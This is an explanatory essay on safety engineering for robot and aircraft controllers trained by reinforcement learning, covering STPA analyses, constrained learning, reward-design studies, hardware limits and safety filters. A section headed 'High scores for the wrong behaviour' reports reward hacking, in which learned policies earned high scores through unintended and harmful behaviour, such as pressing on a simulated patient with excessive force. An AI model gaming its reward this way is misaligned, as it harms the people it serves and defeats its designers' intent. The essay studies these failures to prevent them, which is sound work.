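The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners tried STPA on a learned controller at the concept stage. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) used it to find design requirements for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A human pilot would fly the lead aircraft, and a neural network trained by RL would fly a wingman into formation with it. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, an experimental aircraft based on the F-16.

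A safety filter would alter any command from the network that brought the aircraft too close together or took the wingman out of its permitted airspace. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot on board if the wingman exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed or roll. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

Hobbs and colleagues identified five losses and six hazards. Four of the hazards concern flight: too little separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, and a manoeuvre violent enough to hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft. The other two are losing the test data and not carrying out the planned operations. These matter because the purpose of a test flight is to collect data, and repeating a flight to replace lost data would expose the pilots to risk again.

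Their control structure has four parts at the top level (ground station, lead, wingman and other aircraft) and 17 signals inside the wingman. Hobbs and colleagues added six of those signals after their analysis showed that the first version of the diagram lacked them. The six include a report from the network to the crew on its status and faults, and an alert when the component that selects between pilot and network receives no signal. They also realized that the crew would need to input new airspace boundaries during a flight. If the wingman were already too close to a new boundary, the filter could not keep it inside, so they added a check that runs before the new boundary reaches the filter. Such changes are easy to make before the aircraft's software is written.

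The requirements show how far the analysis could reach into each component. For the signal from the network to the filter, there are five:

- The developers must train the network with penalties for breaking certain limits, with the filter running, or both.
- The network must output a default value if it has a fault.
- The pilot must receive notice of network faults.
- The team must check that the network has time to record its data as well as compute its commands.
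- The network, the airframe and the filter must run on synchronized clocks.

Only the first concerns what the network learns. The limits it mentions include four "soft" safety constraints, which are desirable but which the filter doesn't enforce. One is that the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other.

The 16 requirements for the signal from the filter to the selector are far more specific. The filter must check whether its inputs are plausible. If the network stops sending commands, the filter should work from the last one. Its output must be in the selector's units, because a speed in feet per second would be badly wrong if read as knots. If the crew have switched the filter off, the interface must warn them before they switch it back on when the aircraft are already too close together.

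This imbalance makes sense because engineers design the filter's calculations and can consider how each might go wrong. A single entry covers every way the network could learn a dangerous command, and it gives the cause as training that ignores safety constraints. Until a network existed, nobody could say whether the danger lay in tight turns, high closing speeds or something else. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required components around the network to catch any dangerous command it gave.

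Senczyszyn and colleagues object that naively applying STPA to a learned controller would mean analysing every combination of state and action at once. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this in their example by treating the network as a single component with inputs and outputs. The objection still holds for the loss scenarios, where the analyst needs to know why the network would issue a bad command.

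Because the flight test was hypothetical, it could not test whether the list of hazards was complete. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements in the appendix as work in progress and have not set several numbers, including how often the filter may miss an unsafe command or correct a safe one. The study is good evidence that STPA can improve the design of a system with a learned controller before training, but it gives no evidence about how many accidents those improvements would prevent.

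### Including the developers in the analysis

Analysts can get further without a policy by analysing the people who will produce it. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learning components, and their table lists 29 as modelling only the system in operation. That may be enough for a conventional machine, but a learned one may fail because of its reward or training process, which an operational diagram leaves out.

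Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development to the control structure. It treats the developer as a controller, and decisions such as designing the reward as control actions that can be unsafe. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system trained by RL, where the first unsafe action is designing an incomplete reward function. A developer might reward the main goal but forget a secondary one, and the trained system could then brake wrongly. A team can look for this mistake before training by comparing the reward with the list of hazards.

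DeepSTPA also analyses the layers of the neural network, where its results are less convincing. Qi and colleagues consider the gap between the network's estimate of future reward and the true value, and derive the requirement to "maintain a balance between exploration and exploitation". That is standard advice for RL, and it doesn't specify anything a tester could measure. They conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", though DeepSTPA takes longer. But they graded their own method and didn't count hazards found by independent teams. The idea of treating developers' decisions as control actions doesn't depend on those grades, and it turned out to be necessary for the forest drone.

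### Starting from a trained agent

Senczyszyn and colleagues propose RL-STPA, an adaptation of STPA that keeps its first step and replaces much of the rest with experiments on a trained policy. They trained the drone's policy on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, using a reward that covered the mission's objectives and basic safety constraints. They then looked at successful flights and divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

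The mission is divided into phases only for testing. Training on the whole mission lets the policy find strategies that balance several goals, while testing one phase at a time makes it easier to see which part goes wrong. In the obstacle avoidance test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and has to reach a point equally far away on the other side. This isolates the manoeuvre, but on a full mission the drone might come out of the previous turn at an awkward speed or angle, so its success rate in the test may not carry over.

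Testers next disturb the policy systematically. The disturbances can include sensor noise, a lidar with up to half its view blocked, delayed readings, sluggish motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. The testers vary the strength of each disturbance, record the flights, and look for conditions that correlate with unsafe commands. They can then restrict operation to the conditions in which the policy performed well, or change the reward and the training conditions, retrain, and repeat the tests.

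The published drone results cover obstacle avoidance with changes in wind and in the number of trees, with 20 runs per condition. The last column below gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, using a standard calculation for a small number of runs.

| Wind, with a single tree | Successful runs | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
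| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 (95%) | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 (55%) | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 (40%) | 78% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

### Examining the wind results

The fall from 95% to 55% is too large to attribute to chance, because a gap at least that wide would occur less than 1% of the time if the policy were equally reliable in both winds. The difference between 55% and 40% is only three runs and could easily be chance. So the policy becomes much less reliable somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, but these tests can't show whether it gets even worse in a gale.

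The perfect scores need more caution. If the true chance of failure in each run is $p$, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A policy that failed one run in eight would have about a 7% chance of passing every run. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure, which is modest work in simulation.

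A larger problem is that a flight counted as a success whether the drone narrowly missed the tree or passed well clear of it. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that in the easiest conditions they tested, calm air with a single tree, the drone got past the tree every time, but it also broke the minimum separation of 0.25 metres, which is the first hazard on their own list. The success rate does not show this. Their penalty for flying too close, which rises from zero at the minimum separation to 5 at contact, could distinguish near misses from safe passes, but their table of wind results gives only success rates.

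They nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence doesn't support this, because the policy broke a stated safety constraint in calm air and failed one run in 20 at the top of the approved wind range. A drone crossing a forest also has to pass many trees. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would get past ten trees on only about 60% of its trips. The restriction on obstacle size is also a poor match for a forest, where trees vary in size and often stand in clusters like the one that caused two failures in 20 runs.

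Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to the findings by adding stages of training with wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles, but they left the results of retraining to future work. Feeding hazards back into training is one of the method's three main contributions, and the demonstration doesn't test whether it works. Retraining might have fixed the problem in wind, or it might have made the drone fly more cautiously in calm air and lengthened its trips.

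The demonstration also includes no comparison with an ordinary robustness test. Wind is an obvious thing to vary for a small drone, and a tester unfamiliar with STPA would probably have tried it. The 0.25-metre limit, which came from the hazard list, was less obvious, and without it the calm flights would have looked faultless.

### Joining the two analyses

A team could have found some of the drone's problems earlier than others. They could have found the missing penalty for flying too close before training, because the operating requirements specified the minimum gap. A developer who compared the reward with those requirements could have noticed that nothing enforced the gap strongly enough. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, but the comparison would have taken an afternoon, while the training run took 20 million steps.

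An analyst could have put wind on the list of test conditions from the start, because the control structure shows that the policy has no direct measurement of it, and the distance calculation shows that a crosswind leaves less room to turn. But nobody could have calculated on paper that this policy would fail nine times out of 20 at 9 metres per second, because that figure depends on what the policy learned.

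The flights revealed a hazard missing from the team's table. For avoidance, the table listed only manoeuvres that were too weak as unsafe. In medium wind, the policy made some manoeuvres too weak and others too strong, and a manoeuvre that is too strong can be as dangerous as one that is too weak. A careful analyst might have added overly strong manoeuvres to the table, but only the flights could show that this policy made them.

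The analysis on paper should therefore come first and determine what the team tests. For each unsafe command on the list, the team chooses something to measure in every run, such as the smallest gap from the tree or the distance at which the drone began to turn. Each context becomes a test condition. The constraints become pass marks, set before the team has seen any results or has a policy it wants to approve. If the forest drone's testers had used the 0.25-metre constraint as a pass mark, they could not have recorded 100% in calm air.

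The test results then need to go back into the analysis done on paper. RL-STPA returns them only to the division into phases, and its two outputs, operating limits and changes to training, leave the hardware as it is. After a failure in wind, the team should also revisit the control structure and the loss scenarios, because the remedy might be an airspeed sensor, stronger motors or a lower top speed. This is a reason to run the tests first on a rough policy, while the hardware can still be changed, and to repeat them on the final one.

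Retraining the policy means repeating all the flight tests, but the requirement that two components use the same units still applies, and the distance calculation still holds. That calculation can also show when retraining is pointless. If the drone needs 11 metres to get around a tree at full speed in a crosswind, and its lidar detects the trunk at 9 metres, more training flights in wind won't teach the policy to make that turn. They might teach it to slow down, but an engineer could have required that from the start.

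## Turning safety requirements into rewards and constraints

Engineers have to translate a written requirement into numbers before it can affect training. For example, they can turn "do not collide" into a penalty subtracted from the reward for each collision, a cap on the average number of collisions, or a rule that must hold at every time step. A policy that satisfies one of these versions can badly violate another.

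### A penalty and its break-even point

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the robot collides at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of $k$, training maximizes the average of $\sum_t (r_t - k\,c_t)$. Suppose the delivery robot earns 5 units of reward for a delivery by its ordinary route and collides on 1% of those trips. A shortcut through a crowded market earns 2 more units and adds 5 percentage points of collision risk, which brings it to 6%. The shortcut raises the average score whenever

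$$2 > 0.05\,k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad k < 40$$

The shortcut gains 2 units of reward over the ordinary route but has a 0.05 probability of incurring a penalty of 10, so the expected penalty is only $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. The learner takes the shortcut because it comes out 1.5 units ahead on average. The ordinary route is better only if the penalty exceeds 40.

The break-even penalty is the extra reward divided by the extra risk, so to set it, engineers need to know both how bad a collision is and how much reward the policy could gain by risking one. But the policy may find shortcuts they haven't thought of. If a different shortcut earned the same 2 units for one extra percentage point of risk, the break-even penalty would be 200.

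Designers also can't simply choose an enormous penalty. Above 500, the expected penalty from the ordinary route's 1% risk exceeds the 5 units earned for the delivery, so a robot that never leaves the depot scores highest. In the original example, any penalty between 40 and 500 makes the ordinary route the best choice. But if the shortcut added only 0.2 percentage points of risk, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to make the shortcut score worse than the ordinary route, and at that level the robot would score highest by staying in the depot. No penalty would then make the ordinary route the best choice.

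A penalty for collisions doesn't limit how many happen, either during training or afterwards. The learner also has to collide many times to find out that a shortcut is riskier than a longer route.

### A limit on expected cost

The next approach keeps safety separate from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected safety cost stays under a limit $d$:

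$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

If $c_t$ counts collisions, $d$ is the number of collisions per mission that the team will accept. People can discuss that figure without knowing the scale of the reward. However, it limits only the average, so a cap of 0.1 allows $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ collisions in 1,000 missions. If 100 of those missions pass a playground and the robot hits someone on each of them, the policy still complies. The cap also allows the market shortcut, because its 6% collision rate is below 10%.

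A cap of 0.02 still allows the shortcut on one trip in five, since $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.06 = 0.02$. A policy that can choose its route at random will use this whole allowance and leave no margin, as Liu and colleagues described.

Engineers often solve a CMDP by turning the limit back into a penalty and letting the training program adjust its size. The program works with the Lagrangian

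$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] - d\right)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ plays the part of the penalty. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the average cost $\hat{J}_C$, and then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses an update of this form for groups of learners that train together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty on violations, which rises while the cost is over its limit and can fall when the policy becomes cautious.

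Suppose the cap is 0.02, the step size is 100, and the policy adapts fully between updates. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the policy always takes the shortcut. The average cost is then 0.06, and each update raises $\lambda$ by $100 \times (0.06 - 0.02) = 4$. The multiplier takes about ten updates to reach 40, the same break-even value as before, and the policy takes the shortcut throughout. Once $\lambda$ passes 40, the policy drops the shortcut and the average cost falls to 0.01. The multiplier then falls by 1 per update until it is below 40 and the policy takes the shortcut again. Over many rounds, the policy takes the shortcut about a fifth of the time, which meets the cap on average, but the policy saved at the end of training takes it either always or never.

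Neural networks change more gradually than this, but oscillation is still a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a broadly recognized challenge even with a single multiplier. One remedy, borrowed from industrial controllers, adjusts the multiplier according to the size and trend of the current violation as well as the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. Its experiments ran in simulation, and it leaves physical robots to future work.

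### A rule for every time step

A per-step rule removes the averaging. It could require the delivery robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from the nearest person at every step. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. If $d_t$ is the distance in metres at step $t$, the rule is $\Box\,(d_t \ge 0.5)$, where the box means "always".

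The notation can also express deadlines. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a vehicle that must stop within three seconds, which is hard to express as a fixed bound on an output. The requirement that the delivery robot slow down when someone comes too close could be

$$\Box\left(d_t < 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,1]}\; v_t < 0.3\right)$$

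Here the diamond means "at some moment within the next second", and $v_t$ is the speed in metres per second.

Each run also gets a satisfaction value, which measures how far it was from breaking the rule. For the distance rule, this is the smallest margin during the run, $\min_t (d_t - 0.5)$. If the distances are 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.5 metres, the value is −0.1, so the run violates the rule even though the average distance is 1.2 metres.

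Under what Zhang and colleagues call strict satisfaction, no possible run may have a negative value, however unlikely. This requirement is much stricter than a cap on the average, and ordinary testing can't establish that a controller meets it because there are too many possible runs. They consider it intractable to compute the full range of conditions in which a controller meets the requirement, so they search instead for small changes in conditions that cause a violation. In their illustration, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart when each push has a force of 10 newtons, but the pole falls when the force is 20 newtons.

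Engineers have to translate a safety rule into something that training can use, because writing it down doesn't make the learner obey it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This can make training oscillate more, so the method adds a penalty that reacts to violations immediately. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) caps the probability of violating each constraint and treats violations as reasons to end a training run. The cap is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step, because a cap of 0.1% of steps, for example, would still allow one violation on average in a mission of 1,000 steps.

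| Formulation | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each collision | No limit; the learner finds out about the risk by colliding | No limit; the collision rate depends on what the policy gains by taking risks |
| Cap on expected cost | No limit while the multiplier is still adjusting | The average meets the cap if training has settled and real conditions match the simulator |
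| Per-step rule used as a training target | Violations still occur | Violations may be rare, but nothing rules them out |
| Per-step rule enforced by a safety filter | The rule holds if the filter's model and sensors are accurate and a safe action exists | The same, as long as the filter stays in place |

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. It can happen even when every term in the reward is sensibly weighted, because the reward may measure the wrong thing or leave something out.

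*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as code, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The tests covered simulated tasks such as pressing a button, making a humanoid robot walk, and helping a patient.

One policy, trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward that represented the patient's preferences.

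On the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark's reward was flawed, not just the learned policies.

Watching videos doesn't reliably catch such failures. The raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly on the assistive tasks (0.36), where success can depend on forces that viewers can't see. These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The 3-kilonewton reading, however, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A team that had set a limit on contact force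 and logged the force in every run would have rejected the policy automatically.

### How people design rewards

Engineers usually design a reward by adjusting it until the policy looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on learned driving. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight of these papers, and they had used trial and error in all eight. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem, including the discount factor and the conditions that ended a run.

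Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the consequences. In their survey of 24 RL practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, all with some research experience or an in-depth course in RL. Each had an hour and received $40, with a $10 bonus for a result in the top ten.

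The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent could move, eat or drink. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants knew the exact goal, which was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. They had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

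Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% therefore failed to encode the task in at least one layout, even though the people who wrote them knew the goal and had only four numbers to choose.

Most of them had ranked the four conditions from worst to best without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and 1 for being neither. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks reasonable on its own. The agent collects 0.3 repeatedly and avoids a long walk to the food, during which it might become thirsty.

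A delivery robot could earn more reward by standing still than by making a delivery. Suppose it earns 10 units for a delivery and 0.1 for each step it spends more than a metre from everyone. A delivery that takes 80 steps earns at most 18 units, while standing in an empty corner for 200 steps earns 20.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had "overfit" their reward, which means that a reward they had tried and discarded did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This result is less convincing because each participant tried about four rewards, which gave several chances to find a better one, and the threshold for "better" was only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step run. But a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards supports the general point that a reward that works with one training set-up may fail after a routine change to the software.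 When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the rewards was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07.

The study tested mostly students on one toy task, so the 53% isn't an error rate for professional robotics teams. Professionals have more time and can test more, but they also have to balance many more than four terms, usually without an exact score for the real goal.

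### Constraints on physical robots

Several recent projects have taken constrained learning beyond simulation. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk while keeping its body from tilting too far. Their method, ROGER, changes the weights in the reward as the robot approaches a limit. If $R_j$ is the estimated size of penalty $j$ and $\tau_j$ is its limit, the weight on forward speed is

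$$\lambda_0 = 1 - \min\left(1,\; \sum_j \left(\frac{R_j}{\tau_j}\right)^2\right)$$

When the robot rolls to half the limit and doesn't pitch, speed keeps 75% of its weight. At the limit, speed has zero weight and only the penalties count. The program recalculates the weights at every step, so it doesn't have to wait several rounds for a multiplier to increase.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first compared methods in simulation, counting violations throughout training. With a reward for speed alone, the estimated probability of exceeding the tilt limit was 85%. A Lagrangian method reduced it to 2%. A fixed penalty did better, with three violations in 25,000 steps, but only after a search for the right settings. ROGER had one violation in 50,000 steps. CRPO, an existing method that ignores the reward whenever a penalty exceeds its tolerance, had none in 25,000. But they cite an earlier study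 in which a four-legged robot trained with CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

ROGER's advantage over CRPO and the fixed penalty was speed. The simulated robot reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with roughly 0.3 for the other two. (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe this as a 50% improvement, although those figures would make it about 100%.)

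They then trained the physical robot from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, and it never fell. A wheeled frame with slack ropes was there to catch it. By the calculation used for the forest drone, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% per trial. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say that their method doesn't rule out falls in less stable machines, such as a simulated one-legged hopper. The method currently handles only limits on the robot's own body, such as tilt, so it would not cover the delivery robot's distance from people.

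In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to stand up from awkward positions using constraints instead of a reward. The robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels. The constraints included reaching the right final pose, not falling and not touching the floor with the body, and Lagrange multipliers set their weights. In simulation, five hand-written rewards failed to produce the target pose. The policy trained on constraints stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

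The constraint on body contact had a limit of zero, but training enforced it only approximately: in simulation, the body still touched the floor for 0.6% of the task on average. The approach also suits tasks with a clear end state better than open-ended ones, such as walking as fast as possible.

Other teams train in simulation and rely on the constraints to make the transfer to hardware safer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* transfers its policy directly to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on feet without soles. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a conventional controller with hard and soft constraints between the policy and a six-legged robot's joints, and tested the robot on snow-covered slopes and stairs. Engineers can change those constraints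 after training, which they can't do with a penalty that has already shaped the policy.

### Agreeing the requirements before writing the reward

If the people responsible for the delivery robot decide before training that 2 units of reward don't justify 5 extra percentage points of collision risk, the engineers know that any collision penalty below 40 is too low. They can also check a draft reward with the metric proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares a person's preferences between sets of possible runs with the preferences that the reward implies.

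The metric compares sets of runs, which can reveal flaws in a reward that a comparison of two single runs can miss. With a collision penalty of 10 units, a shortcut that ends in a collision scores 8 units less than an ordinary trip without a collision, so a reviewer who compared only those two runs would approve the reward. But 100 shortcuts earn 200 extra units and lose only 50 for the five additional collisions, so they score 150 units more than 100 ordinary trips. The metric can still mislead if people state preferences they don't hold.

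Setting requirements early also lets engineers see where to expect conflicts. Before training their delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues identified the limits on collisions and time in unsafe zones as requirements that could conflict with reaching the destination. The engineers then knew which requirements might need a penalty or a separate constraint.

Agreeing on requirements gives the team a way to notice a mistake in the reward, but it doesn't guarantee a correct one. The participants in the grid experiment knew their goal exactly, and more than half still wrote an incorrect reward. Booth and colleagues advise defining two versions of the reward, one that states the real task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The team can then adjust the second version freely and judge every policy by the first. None of these studies compares teams that agree on requirements first with teams that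 don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Some requirements are hard to state well until a policy exists. When Ishihara and colleagues trained their simulated robot with constraints only on its final pose and on falling, its legs swung at up to about 3 radians per second. Adding a constraint on body contact reduced contact with the floor, but the legs swung at up to about 9 radians per second. A further constraint on swing speed brought this down to about 1. Ishihara and colleagues don't say when they thought of the swing limit, but a designer who had never seen the legs swing so fast could easily have left it out.

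Designers also tend to have particular situations in mind when they write a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenarios, and has the machine act cautiously in situations that this evidence does not cover. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations in which a draft reward produces bad behaviour, so that the designer can correct it. In one case, a reward for a simulated car led to a crash on a road with only two other vehicles, a situation that a designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped.

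Imrie and colleagues likewise note that reward hacking may reveal requirements that lack detail, and that the team should then go back and revise them. Adding a limit after seeing a policy is usually harmless, but relaxing one is riskier because the team may be loosening the requirement to suit the policy it has. Suppose the requirement allows 0.005 collisions per mission, but the first policy collides on 1% of trips even by the ordinary route. Raising the cap to 0.01 would let the policy pass without making the robot any safer. If further training doesn't help, the team can meet the original cap by having the robot make half as many deliveries, or it can reconsider the robot's sensors, brakes and top speed.

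## Hardware limits, operator control and backup controllers

Machine builders conventionally remove a hazard by design if they can, then add protection against what remains, and rely on warnings only for the rest. For the delivery robot, removing a hazard could mean making it so light and slow that a collision hurts nobody. Protection could be a soft bumper or an automatic brake, and a warning could be a beeper or a note in the manual about school gates.

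Warnings come last because they work only if someone notices and responds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 hard in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice alarm sounded in the cockpit and the instructor radioed three times, but the student could not respond. An automatic system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

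### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

Physical limits suit a learned controller because nobody has to predict what the policy will do. Suppose the delivery robot hits someone who can't move away, such as a person standing against a wall. If the robot has mass $m$ and speed $v$, and its bumper gives way by a distance $s$, the average force is

$$F = \frac{m v^2}{2s}$$

A 40-kilogram robot that hits something at 2 metres per second exerts an average force of 8,000 newtons if its hard shell compresses by 1 centimetre. A foam bumper that compresses by 10 centimetres reduces this to 800 newtons. Halving the speed then reduces it to 200, and halving the weight as well reduces it to 100. The calculation assumes that the motors have stopped pushing, so their force also needs a limit. The policy that pressed on a simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons could not have done so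 if the mechanism could exert only 100.

Engineers can also shrink the action space, which is the range of commands the policy can issue. The simplest way is a clamp, which replaces any command $u$ outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one:

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \max(-u_{\max},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u))$$

If the circuit that drives the motors applies the clamp, it keeps working after a faulty update to the policy.

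Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, temporarily limited the commands sent to an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator, whose controller learned on the real machine without any training in simulation. They capped each joint's valve command at 50% of the maximum in the first round of learning and raised the cap by 10 percentage points each round. A separate rule removed any part of a command that would push a joint beyond its permitted range. Each round had ten six-second movements, so the cap reached 100% after about five minutes. In one run, the arm still strayed far from its path after three minutes and followed it consistently only after 20. Raising the cap only when the tracking error fell would have been more cautious. Neither the cap nor the range rule would protect a person within the arm's reach, and Canales and colleagues leave sensing of the surroundings and explicit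 safety constraints to future work.

A tight limit can also prevent a machine from escaping danger. In *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, Sun and Fleming (2022) give the example of a car merging into traffic when the only gap requires more acceleration than the car can deliver, so no controller can find a safe merge. Capping acceleration to make a car gentler makes such situations more common, so engineers need to check the cap against the manoeuvres the car may need in an emergency.

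### What one metre of sensing allows

The stopping-distance formula from the doorway example combines several of these hardware choices. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 \times 0.1 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

If its sensors detect obstacles only 1 metre ahead, it can't stop in time and hits the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second. Setting the stopping distance equal to the sensor range $D$ gives the highest safe speed:

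$$v_{\max} = -a t + \sqrt{a^2 t^2 + 2 a D} \approx 1.81 \text{ metres per second}$$

Software added later can't recover the missing 0.2 metres, because a retrained policy or a safety filter would receive the same reading at the same distance. Braking from 2 metres per second takes one metre, so even a computer that reacted instantly would leave no margin. Either kind of software could limit the robot to 1.81 metres per second, but each trip would take about 10% longer. To keep the original speed, the team would need sensors that reach 1.2 metres or brakes that can slow the robot at 2.5 metres per second squared.

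The figure of 1.81 also depends on several assumptions. Sun and Fleming recommend recording every design limit together with the assumptions that make it valid. Their example is an electric aircraft that can hold a steady angle of descent only if its battery has enough charge and the crosswind is light enough. The robot's limit assumes dry pavement, accurate sensors and an obstacle that stays where it is:

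| Change to the example | Highest speed at which the robot stops in time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81 m/s |
| Sensor may overestimate distance by 0.2 m | 1.60 m/s |
| Wet pavement reduces braking to 1.2 m/s² | 1.43 m/s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| Faster computer removes the whole delay | 2.00 m/s |
| Better brakes deliver 3 m/s² | 2.17 m/s |
| Better sensor reaches 2 m | 2.64 m/s |

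The sensor error, the wet pavement and the approaching person together reduce the limit to about 0.45 metres per second, a third of walking pace.

### Safe now and safe later

A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1 metre away hasn't broken a rule against collisions, but it will if its brakes can't stop it within that metre. Safety engineers therefore distinguish between states that break no rule and the smaller set of states from which the machine can still avoid breaking one.

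The **admissible set** contains every state that satisfies the safety limits at this moment. If $p$ is the distance to the obstacle, the robot's admissible set is simply $p \ge 0$. A **control-invariant set** is a part of the admissible set that the machine can always stay inside. From every state in it, at least one command within the machine's physical limits keeps the machine in the set. For the robot, such a set is

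$$p - v\,t - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

At 1 metre and 2 metres per second, the left-hand side is −0.2, so the state is admissible but outside this set. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. Training cannot enlarge the control-invariant set, although better brakes can.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) defines the control-invariant set as the admissible states from which some command leads to another admissible state. That condition is too weak on its own, because a robot 0.3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second would meet it for one more tenth of a second and then crash. The definition in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues requires the machine to be able to stay in the set indefinitely.

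A safety filter replaces any command that would take the machine out of its control-invariant set. Engineers can verify the filter without analysing the neural network. They don't have to repeat that work when they retrain the policy, but they do if they change the brakes, because that changes the set.

The filter can use only what the sensors detect. If the sensors reach only 1 metre, engineers have to assume that an obstacle may stand just beyond that range, so the filter must limit the robot to 1.81 metres per second even on an empty street.

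### Switching to a backup controller

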